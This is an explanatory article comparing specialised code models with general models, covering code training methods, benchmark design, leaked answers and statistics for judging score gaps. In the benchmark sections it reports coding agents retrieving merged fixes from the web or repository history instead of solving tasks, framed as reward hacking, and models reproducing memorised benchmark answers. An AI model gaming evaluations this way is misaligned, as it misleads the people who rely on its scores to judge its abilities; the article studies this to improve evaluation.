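# Specialised code models and general chat models for software engineering: which does better where, and why their code can be outdated or generic

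## What a specialised code model is

A specialised code model is a large language model that has had a further round of training, mostly on code and programming tasks. Developers first train a large language model on an enormous amount of writing. It then answers questions, summarises documents or writes software by producing one plausible piece of text after another. Most people use these models as general assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Specialised code models include OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, Composer 2 from the code-editor company Cursor, and SWE-2 from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. General models such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 5.5 are trained for all kinds of work, including code. Programmers can often pick either kind from the same menu, and both kinds can produce code that calls outdated library functions or ignores a project's conventions.

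Specialised code models and general chat models are less distinct than their names suggest, and the boundary between them has shifted considerably since 2021. It depends on how a model is trained on code.

### How code gets into a model

A model works on tokens: short strings such as a word, a piece of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so as to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. For a text of tokens x₁ … x_T, that means lowering the loss

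−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

To generate text, the software running the model draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After `for i in range(`, most of the probability goes to continuations like `len` or a small number, because those usually came next in the training files. The loss measures how well the model predicts the training text, including its bugs and old habits, not whether the code runs.

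Pretraining is the long initial run over all kinds of text, including web text that contains code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that GPT-3, OpenAI's general model of 2020, could write simple Python programs from a docstring (the short description at the top of a function), although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for code. A modest share of code in the training data makes a large difference. GPT-J, a general model with 6 billion parameters, had trained on a dataset that was 8% GitHub code. It solved 11.4% of the 164 small programming problems that Chen and colleagues had written by hand, while OpenAI's GPT models solved almost none.

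Continued pretraining takes a finished base model and trains it further on next-token prediction, using data that is mostly code. The 2021 Codex is a standard example. Chen and colleagues called this step fine-tuning, a word people still use loosely for any later training. They collected Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, removed files that looked machine-generated or had very long lines, and kept 159 GB. They then trained GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters for 100 billion tokens. GPT-3's vocabulary suited prose but used too many tokens for indentation, so they added tokens for runs of spaces, which cut the number of tokens needed for code by about 30%. The largest Codex solved 28.8% of the test problems at the first attempt, while a GPT model of the same size solved none.

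Surprisingly, they found that starting from a trained GPT model brought no improvement over starting from scratch, possibly because the code dataset was so large, though it did make training faster. That finding concerns short Python functions, and it may not hold for tasks where a model has to understand a long bug report.

Fine-tuning on examples uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. Chen and colleagues trained Codex further on standalone, correctly implemented functions, and the resulting model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the test problems. The test also asked for standalone functions, so the correctness of the examples may not fully explain the gain.

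Reinforcement learning uses no target text. The model attempts a task, a program runs tests on the result, and training shifts the model towards attempts that scored well. Two very different-looking solutions can earn the same reward. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* describes GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025, as GPT-5 trained this way on real coding tasks. OpenAI wanted the model to follow instructions precisely, run tests repeatedly until they passed, and write code in the style people prefer in a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase). Tests cannot score style, so part of the reward presumably came from another source.

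### Completing code between existing lines

Plain next-token prediction uses only the code before the cursor, which is a limitation when editing a file because the code after the cursor matters too. For example, an import statement at the top of a file depends on functions further down.

Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, studied a simple remedy that earlier groups had tried in similar forms. They cut a document at two random points into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, then moved the middle to the end and added marker tokens to show where each piece begins. The model still predicts from left to right, but it has read the text on both sides by the time it reaches the middle. In an editor, the software sends the text before the cursor, the text after it and the marker for the middle. The model then writes until it produces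 an end marker, which signals that its text connects with the code below. If it produces no end marker within a reasonable length, the text often doesn't connect properly.

They also trained on a version that puts the suffix first, which keeps the stored computation for the code below the cursor valid as the programmer types.

To test whether rearranging documents harms ordinary writing, Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on code and separately on prose. Ordinary left-to-right loss was the same whether they rearranged half the documents or none. Teaching a model to fill gaps afterwards, by fine-tuning, took a lot of extra computation. They recommended that developers train future models on rearranged documents by default, including general models, so the ability to fill a gap does not by itself mark a model as specialised.

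### Pass rates, agents and context windows

Both groups of researchers ran the generated code instead of comparing it with a reference answer. Chen and colleagues found that correct and incorrect programs had heavily overlapping scores on BLEU, a standard measure of textual similarity. Bavarian and colleagues found that models trained with different settings could have almost the same loss but differ widely in how much working code they produced. The usual measure is therefore the pass rate, the share of tasks on which the model's code passes the tests.

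A pass rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. If a model writes n programs for a task and c of them pass, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all k programs come from the failures. With 200 programs and 10 successes, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 41%. Codex went from 28.8% with one attempt to 70.2% with a hundred. The higher number assumes that somebody already has tests with which to pick out the good program, and a person waiting for an autocomplete suggestion does not.

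In 2021 the task was to write a single function. Much of the work now goes to coding agents, which are models that read files, edit them and run commands in a loop until a task is done. The model only emits text, including requests to open a file or run a test suite. The harness, the software around the model, carries out those requests, returns the results and supplies the standing instructions. A model's success therefore depends partly on its harness, and developers may train a model for a particular one. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes that model as optimised for work "in Codex or similar environments", where Codex means OpenAI's own agent.

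The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. GPT-5.3-Codex has a window of 400,000 tokens, or roughly 40,000 lines of code at perhaps ten tokens a line. That is enough for a small project but much less than many company codebases need. The general model GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1.05 million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Models*.

The training cut-off is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. It is 31 August 2025 for GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised model, and 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, a general one. A library version released in December 2025 is missing from GPT-5.3-Codex's training data but may well be in GPT-6 Astra's. How current a model's knowledge is depends on when the developer trained it, so a specialised model that has been on sale for a long time can easily be more out of date than a newer general model.

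### Models and products with the same name

"Codex" has referred to three things. In 2021 it was the model that Chen and colleagues described. In 2025 and 2026 it was part of the names of a series of models, from codex-1 to GPT-5.3-Codex. It is also an agent product, which programmers use from the terminal, from an editor or on the web. OpenAI's *Codex Models* explains that users can set the agent to any model, not only a Codex model, from any provider, as long as the model supports a compatible programming interface. The sample configuration there selects GPT-5.5, a general model.

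GitHub Copilot has always been a product rather than a model. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, it started in 2021 with the original Codex as its only model. By 2025 it used GPT-4.1, a general model, by default and offered Claude and Gemini models in a menu. In July 2026 GitHub listed nine models for Copilot that came directly from OpenAI, of which only GPT-5.3-Codex was a specialised code model. GitHub describes the hosting of inline suggestions, which appear as the user types, separately from the hosting of the menu models, so the model a user picks for chat may not be the one that completes a line of code.

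This makes older comparisons easy to misread. A 2022 result for "Copilot" concerns a descendant of GPT-3 trained on public code, while one from late 2026 may concern Claude. Without the date and the selected model, readers can't learn much from either result about specialised models in general.

### From Codex to GPT-5.4

For a while after 2021, general models wrote code badly, and the model trained on code did noticeably better. OpenAI nonetheless announced in March 2023 that it would discontinue its first Codex models, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* now lists a general model as their replacement. In 2023 and 2024, developers who published their models for anyone to download took over much of the work on specialised models. Meta made Code Llama by continuing to pretrain the general Llama 2 on code, and Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder from Qwen2.5 in much the same way. StarCoder, from the BigCode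 research collaboration, and the first DeepSeek-Coder were instead trained mostly on code from the beginning.

OpenAI returned to specialised code models in 2025 with codex-1 and then GPT-5-Codex. This time it started with a general model that could already program and gave it extra training on long agent tasks. The series soon broadened beyond coding. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, combined its predecessor's coding performance with GPT-5.2's reasoning and professional knowledge, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company also presented it as a tool for making slide decks and spreadsheets, and reported that it matched GPT-5.2 on a test of office work across 44 occupations. There was no general reasoning model of the same generation to compare it with, because OpenAI never released a GPT-5.3 Thinking, as The Decoder's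 *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* noted.

OpenAI merged the two lines a month later, in March 2026, when it released GPT-5.4, its first mainline reasoning model to include the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. It said it chose the name partly to simplify the choice between models in Codex. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored within three points of each other on the coding benchmarks that OpenAI published. OpenAI says GPT-5.4 "incorporates" the earlier model's coding abilities, which could mean that it trained on the same programming tasks or that it acquired the abilities some other way.

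Specialised and general models now differ in degree. General models are also trained on a great deal of code, and their developers can use every training stage described above. The two kinds of model are also marketed in similar terms. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) presents two general models under the heading "A new standard for professional work". GitHub's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026), which announces the same models for Copilot, describes them as "designed for agentic coding and code review". A specialised model still differs in the balance of its later training, which outsiders seldom see in detail.

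### Specialised models on offer in late 2026

OpenAI still offers developers one separate Codex model, GPT-5.3-Codex, but plans to shut it down on 1 April 2027. In late November 2026, OpenAI's catalogue, *All models*, marked GPT-5.3-Codex as deprecated, which means that OpenAI has announced the model's retirement but customers can still use it until the shutdown date. The catalogue marked every other Codex model as shut down.

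| Codex models | Shutdown date | Replacement OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci and code-cushman (the first Codex models) | 23 March 2023* | GPT-4o |
| codex-mini-latest | 12 February 2026 | GPT-5-Codex-Mini |
| GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2-Codex | 23 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 23 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1 April 2027 | GPT-6 Sol |

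*OpenAI lists code-davinci-002 a second time, with a shutdown date of 4 January 2024.

Every replacement is a general model, except the stopgap for codex-mini-latest. OpenAI classes Codex models as specialised variants and promises at least three months' notice before retiring one, compared with six for its main models. The models that closed in July 2026 got three months' notice, but GPT-5.3-Codex is getting six.

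The catalogue covers models that developers use through OpenAI's API. It does not list the small, very fast model that OpenAI previewed in February 2026 in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*, so it does not show whether ChatGPT subscribers still have that model. Subscribers lost GPT-5.3-Codex itself in the summer. In *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer complained that GPT-5.5 felt "much more general-purpose" and used far more tokens on everyday engineering. This is one user's impression, but developers could plausibly want a specialised model for its speed and lower cost on routine work, even when a general model is stronger overall.

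Other companies have continued to make specialised models, and new ones were still coming out in November 2026. Copilot's July 2026 model list included Microsoft's MAI-Code-1-Flash and Kimi K2.7 Code, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor trains its Composer models from general ones, and Cognition does the same for its SWE models.

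## How to compare two models for programming work

A team that wants to know whether a specialised code model or a general one will do its work better should test both in the harness it would use for that work. Researchers who want to know whether the extra training on code helped need two models that differ in little besides that training, and commercial models rarely come in such pairs. Most published scores don't exactly suit either purpose.

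### Setting up a fair test

The most useful tasks are changes the team has already made to its own code. The evaluator picks fifty or a hundred merged pull requests, restores the repository to its state before each one, and writes each request as a colleague would have. The tests that came with the change stay hidden until the model has finished. If the code is public, the changes should be newer than both models' training cut-offs. The restored copy should contain no later history, because an agent can search the history for the finished fix.

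Results on other people's code may not carry over to a team's own, because its mix of languages and frameworks can reverse an average ranking. *IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models the same 17 tools and 80 tasks from eight unpublished repositories. On one Java task, the general model GPT-5.2 had a success rate of 100%, while the specialised GPT-5.1 Codex Max had 0%. Both had 100% on a task in an event-handling service, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never solved that task.

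The best way to isolate the effect of specialisation is to compare a specialised model with the model its developer started from. Cursor trained Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 (Cursor, *Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026), and Cognition trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3 (Cognition, *Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). Kimi K3 had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on coding tasks, so comparing it with SWE-2 shows what Cognition added, not the whole effect of specialisation. Two models that don't share a base should at least be close in size and release date. A bigger model usually does better whatever its training, and a newer one has a later training-data cut-off and benefits from some months of general progress. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts, so in practice people match models on price instead of size.

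Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model works before it finishes, also needs to match. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article from Cursor, Jain reported that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5% at low effort and 91.2% at maximum on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bug fixes in several programming languages. Some of that gain came from looking up known fixes, but when the model could not access them, its scores still ranged from 74.4% to 82.0%.

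The harness can change which of two models scores higher. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, OpenAI reported 75.1% for GPT-5.4 and 77.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives 66.5% for GPT-5.4 and 64.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex in Cursor's harness. OpenAI's safety filters refused five of the tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Cursor counted these refusals as failures, each of which lowered the score by more than a point. The harness mattered about as much for Kimi K2.5, which scored 65.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's tests and 73.0% in its developer's tests.

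Benchmark scores also depend on the computing resources available to the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports tests of one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, under six different resource limits. The model scored 6 points higher under the loosest limit than under the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and score differences stayed within noise. Beyond that, the agent started solving tasks it otherwise couldn't. On one statistics task with a tight memory limit, some models run out of memory installing large Python libraries before they write any of the solution, while others succeed by writing the mathematics from scratch. The limit therefore favours the second approach, regardless of which model is the better programmer.

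Both models should also get the same documentation, project files and instruction files. If one model's context window is too small to hold them, a buyer should count that against it.

### What the main benchmarks ask and how they grade

Testing on one's own code takes days, so most people start with published benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
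| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | A bug report or request and a Python repository | Hidden tests pass |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,865, of which 731 are public | A request for a larger change and a repository | Hidden tests pass |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 | 89 | An instruction and a working computer environment | Tests on the finished environment pass |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | The same, with harder and more varied work | The same |
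| CursorBench | Private | A short request from a real Cursor session | Correct result; Cursor also measures quality, cost and behaviour |
| FrontierCode | 150 in version 1.1 | A short request and the project's guidelines | No fault that would block a merge, then a weighted quality score |

SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from 12 open-source projects, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Each problem pairs a GitHub issue with the pull request that resolved it. The model gets the issue and the repository from before the fix. To complete the task, its code must pass all the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, as well as all the regression tests that passed both before and after.

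SWE-Bench Pro grades in the same way, but its tasks require changes that could take a professional hours or days. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the problems come from 41 repositories: 11 supply the public set, 12 supply a set that Scale AI holds back, and 18 belong to startups. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* counts 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript.

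A Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction, a container (an isolated computer environment), a set of tests and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). The agent might have to compile a program, train a model or repair a server. Scores depend heavily on the benchmark version. The Terminal-Bench team (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1, and the score for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose by 12.1%. Version 3.0 was a new set of 74 harder tasks, some of them outside programming, with outputs such as music scores and engineering drawings. For version 4.0, the team removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and warned that older results need to be rerun.

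Two models can score about the same on an easy benchmark and very differently on a harder one. Cognition reported that SWE-2 scored 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, slightly above the general model Claude Fable 5.1 at 91.4%. On version 4 of the benchmark, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Part of that gap may come from tasks outside programming, which a specialised model is less likely to do well.

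Cursor built CursorBench because it found that public benchmark scores only loosely tracked usefulness. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* makes four criticisms of public benchmarks. First, they cover a narrow range of work. SWE-bench is mostly isolated bug fixes, and some Terminal-Bench tasks, such as computing chess moves, are closer to puzzles. Second, their prompts specify too much, or their tests reject valid alternatives. Third, their tasks leak into training data, and different models get similar scores. For instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, although the two were further apart on more varied tasks. Fourth, they mostly check whether the code works, while developers also care about readability, delay, cost and how the agent behaves during a session.

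CursorBench uses requests that Cursor's engineers made to an agent. The median reference solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7–10 in SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual. The median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185–3,055 in public benchmarks. In one task, an engineer complains that a retry loop reports failure after a later attempt succeeded, and points to a file and some logs. The cause is a bug in the tool that translates the code, and the logs contain unrelated warnings. This is closer to ordinary work than a carefully written issue is, although a longer change isn't necessarily harder.

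FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark, makes tasks harder by grading them more strictly. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers review 296 AI-written pull requests, and they would have rejected many that passed the tests (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). Lu, Pan and colleagues therefore asked maintainers of 36 open-source projects to write down what they would require before accepting a change (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). The grader checks that the patch solves the problem, breaks nothing, passes the project's style checks and stays within scope. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there hasn't caught the bug. Another language model judges readability and fit with the project's conventions. A patch scores zero if it has any fault that a maintainer marked as blocking.

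One C++ task requires a single function, LOG_WARNING, to handle every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and the remaining lines straight to the error output. A later change to LOG_WARNING would then affect only the first line, and the maintainer had made this a blocking fault. Ordinary tests would have missed it because the program prints the same text either way.

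The main score in FrontierCode 1.1 covers the hardest 100 tasks and is averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition runs models in different harnesses, uses each model's best reasoning effort and gives zero to runs that consulted the known solution. Choosing the best effort level after the fact slightly raises the scores of models with many levels. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a version with 55% more repositories, larger changes and more blocking criteria, including some that the request leaves unstated, such as fixing the same bug in neighbouring code. Scores on the two versions are not comparable; SWE-2 scores 50.0% on version 1.1 and 23.9% on version 2.0.

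Cursor and Cognition both sell models that they score on their own benchmarks. Keeping the tasks private protects against contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the grading. Cursor also has an advantage because it trained Composer 2 in the harness it uses for CursorBench and used its own codebase to choose a base model. Neither company ranked its own model first in its table, which makes deliberate rigging less likely, but a benchmark can favour its owner's model unintentionally.

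### Flawed tests and leaked answers

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it, partly because of flaws in the tests. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task was to add support for type hints to the Python tool pylint, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the request never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out.

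OpenAI audited only the hard problems, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to all 500 tasks. Still, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are bad. A model that wasn't trained on the answers would be unlikely to score far above 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced original fixes or exact wording for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix and its line numbers. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes. This is good evidence that the models' training data included some answers, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points each model gained as a result. A specialised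 model trained on more GitHub code might well have had more of the answers in its training data.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an audit using AI agents flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while human engineers flagged 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of them reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so they can lower or raise a model's score.

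Agents can also look up a benchmark's answers while they work. Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, and it judged that in 63% of the successful ones the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The agent usually found the merged change on the web, and less often in the repository's history. When Cursor removed the history and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings for the same reason.

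These lookups can reverse a comparison between a specialised and a general model. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 79.0% with normal access. With restricted access, Composer 2.5 scored 71.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.2%. Cursor had no commercial reason to publish this result, which makes it easier to believe. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, checks for leaks, any hidden requirements in the tests and a second score on a cleaned set of tasks.

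### How large a gap has to be

Suppose that the tasks are sound. OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 56.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex, a gap of about seven tasks out of 731. Another 731 tasks of the same kind would have given slightly different scores. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For two pass rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n tasks, the standard error of the difference is

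√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ].

The standard error of the difference here is about 2.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from GPT-5.3-Codex being 4 points better to GPT-5.4 being 6 points better. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the scores of 75.1% and 77.3% differ by about two tasks, and the standard error is about 6.4 points. Both gaps are too small relative to their standard errors for a buyer to conclude which model is better.

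This formula treats the two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of tasks. In fact both models attempted the same ones. They probably both solved most of the easy tasks and failed many of the hard or broken ones, and tasks with the same outcome for both models contribute nothing to the difference. A paired test uses only the disagreements. If the first model alone solves b tasks and the second alone solves c, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

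√[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n.

If GPT-5.4 alone solved 59 of the 731 tasks and GPT-5.3-Codex alone solved 52, the standard error would fall from 2.6 points to 1.4. The unpaired formula gives the larger figure because it is equivalent to assuming that the models disagree on about 358 tasks rather than 111. Even the paired test would not separate these two models, because a split of 59 to 52 is well within what chance would produce in 111 coin tosses. But it could detect a real gap of about 3 points, while the unpaired test could only detect a gap of about 5.

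A paired comparison requires both models' results on each task, which developers often leave out of their announcements. A team that runs its own test will have them. If the models' results differ on 15 of 100 tasks, the team can reliably detect only differences in success rate of about 8 percentage points or more.

The same model can give different results from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The variation persisted at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the model choose the most probable token every time. Running each model several times on every task reduces this noise. The analyst can then average each model's results for each task, subtract one model's average from the other's, and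 calculate the standard error from those differences.

Running a benchmark more times does not make up for having few tasks. The leading entry in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* scored 84.7%, with an interval of ±2.1 points. That interval is too narrow to include the uncertainty from the choice of the 89 tasks, which could add as much as 7 or 8 points either way. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups, and even 3 points seems a low threshold for a benchmark this small.

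### Cost, time and quality

Two models with the same score can differ greatly in how long they take and how many tool calls they make. Gunawan and Amien (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Software Engineering Tasks*, gave 11 models five tasks each. The four models with full marks averaged between 44 and 355 seconds per task. On a bug in an inventory program, GPT-5.1 made 3 tool calls and finished in 19 seconds, while Gemini 3 Flash made 917 calls over ten minutes and received the same grade. Each model attempted each task only once, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the differences are large enough to matter.

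A test should record the money and time spent on every attempt, including failures. The average cost of an attempt divided by the pass rate gives the cost per solved task. For example, a model that costs $2 an attempt and succeeds half the time costs $4 per solved task. The developer time spent finding failures can easily cost more than that. Recording how close each failed attempt came to succeeding also helps. On one IDE-Bench task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 91.7% of the tests in each of five attempts but still scored zero. Mateega and colleagues suggest that a small manual correction may suit such cases better than starting again.

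Judging code quality requires a human reviewer. Reviewers should see the two models' patches in random order, without being told which model wrote which, and say whether they would merge each one and how long it would take to correct.

### A comparison that went wrong

*Cross-Task Benchmarking and Evaluation of General-Purpose and Code-Specific Large Language Models* (Das, Bhattacharya and Gupta, 2025) compares CodeLlama-34B, a specialised model with 34 billion parameters, with general models of 7 to 13 billion. The best general model probably scored higher than CodeLlama-34B on tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, but the paper concludes the opposite. It gives CodeLlama-34B a lead of 4.8 to 11.7 points, which would be a remarkable benefit of training on code.

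Their summary table gives only the absolute size of each gap, not which model scored higher or what either model scored. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the gap between CodeLlama-34B and Llama-3-8B is 11.67 points. Llama-3-8B is much more likely to be the one ahead. Meta published an MMLU score of about 67% for it, which would put CodeLlama-34B at about 55%. If CodeLlama-34B were ahead, it would have about 78%, yet Meta reported only about 69% for Llama 2 70B, the largest model in the family from which it made CodeLlama. Extra training on code is very unlikely to have lifted a model half that size so far above it on a general exam.

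Other passages in the paper are also hard to reconcile with its conclusion. Das and colleagues count the mathematics test as an 11-point win for the code model, but write elsewhere that specialised models "in general fail at mathematical reasoning". They recommend Vicuna-7B, a general model, for truthful answers, although they report that CodeLlama-13B beat it on the truthfulness test.

Even with the signs corrected, the comparison would still be flawed. CodeLlama-34B has more than four times as many parameters as Llama-3-8B but came out eight months earlier, so it has an advantage in size and a disadvantage in age. None of the tests required a model to write code that runs. The closest task was explaining Python snippets about 14 tokens long, and Das and colleagues graded the explanations by their similarity to a reference. Llama-2-13B and CodeLlama-13B-Instruct, also on their list, would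 have been a better pair because they have the same size and origin, although CodeLlama-13B-Instruct has had instruction training that Llama-2-13B may lack.

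## Codex and Copilot against general assistants

The cleanest comparisons between specialised and general models come from OpenAI, which has several times trained one of its general models further for coding and published scores for both versions. In 2021 the extra training raised the share of test problems solved from none to more than a quarter. By December 2025 it added a point or two on the coding benchmarks OpenAI reported. Outside researchers have mostly compared products, such as Copilot and ChatGPT, which differ in much more than their models.

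### Codex and GPT in 2021

Chen and colleagues named their hand-written test problems HumanEval. Each problem gives the model the first line of a Python function and a docstring, and the model writes the rest. An average of 7.7 tests per problem check the result. The group wrote new problems because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, where people had already posted solutions to many published exercises.

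The largest Codex model's success rate varied widely between problems. It wrote a correct function in 90% of attempts when the task was to add one to every number in a list, in 17% when it was to add up the odd numbers in even positions, and in about 0.5% when it was to undo a simple scrambling of a string.

The largest Codex scored 28.8%, and the GPT model of the same size scored zero. The two had the same basic design, so nearly all of the gap must come from Codex's training on Python. A Codex with only 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of the problems, slightly more than GPT-J, a general model twenty times its size. Tabnine, a leading autocomplete product of the time, solved 2.6%.

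This is strong evidence that code training helps a model that has seen very little code, but much weaker evidence that it helps a general model already trained on a lot of code, as most have been since. Chen and colleagues also found that Codex struggled when a docstring described a long chain of operations, which may explain some of what happened two years later.

### Copilot, ChatGPT and CodeWhisperer in 2023

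*Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools* (Yetiştiren, Özsoy and colleagues, 2023) tested GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Amazon's CodeWhisperer on the HumanEval problems. Copilot then ran on a Codex model and ChatGPT on GPT-3.5. The researchers ran the tools by hand, in Visual Studio Code for Copilot and CodeWhisperer and in a browser for ChatGPT, and counted a solution as correct if it passed every test. They repeated the experiment twice, once with each function renamed `foo` and once with the docstrings removed.

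| What the tool received | ChatGPT | Copilot | CodeWhisperer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function name and docstring | 65.2% | 46.3% | 31.1% |
| Docstring, with the function renamed `foo` | 61.6% | 42.1% | 27.4% |
| Function name and parameters only | 22.0% | 20.1% | 14.6% |

ChatGPT's 19-point lead over Copilot is too large to be due to chance, but it almost disappears in the last row, where the two tools differ by about three problems. ChatGPT did better when it had a description to follow, but hardly better when it had to guess a function's purpose from its name. This fits the weakness Chen and colleagues had seen in Codex. It suggests that ChatGPT's advantage lay more in understanding English instructions than in knowing Python, although functions that nobody could identify from their names would also narrow the gap between the scores.

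The result is weaker evidence for general models than it appears, because ChatGPT was probably built from a code model and then trained further to follow instructions. OpenAI's index of its models at the time listed code-davinci-002, a Codex model, as the base of earlier GPT-3.5 models. The scores may also reflect contamination, since Chen and colleagues had put HumanEval on GitHub in 2021, early enough for the problems and their solutions to enter the training data of any of the three tools.

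The results also depended on when Copilot was tested. In an earlier study by the same researchers, an older version solved 28.7% of the problems. The newer version solved 18 points more, a gain nearly as large as ChatGPT's lead over it. But the newer version was also completely wrong more often, on 30.5% of problems compared with 20.1%, because the older one had produced many more solutions that passed only some of the tests.

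The tools differed little in code quality, though functions this short leave little room for bad design. SonarQube, a program that checks code for bugs and poor style, found bugs in three of Copilot's solutions, two of ChatGPT's and one of CodeWhisperer's.

The experiment also removed the main advantage of working in an editor. Copilot, unlike ChatGPT, could read a programmer's other files, but a HumanEval problem has no other files. On a real project, Copilot might have made up some of the 19 points by using functions from the project's other files. The results are also outdated, because neither product still uses the models in the study.

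### Why OpenAI withdrew the first Codex models

In March 2023 OpenAI told its API customers that they would lose access to Codex and recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo, the general model behind ChatGPT, as a replacement. A customer posted the email in *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI said it was making the change because its GPT-3.5 models had improved at coding, but it gave no scores. Results published the following month by Yetiştiren and colleagues support OpenAI's claim for short Python functions.

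OpenAI may have withdrawn Codex partly for financial reasons. Codex had been a free trial since 2021, and OpenAI told customers that dropping it would allow more investment in its most capable models. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) noted that people used Codex for many things besides code, partly because it was free. He thought the withdrawal was a strategic mistake because three days' notice would make developers doubt whether they could build on OpenAI's models.

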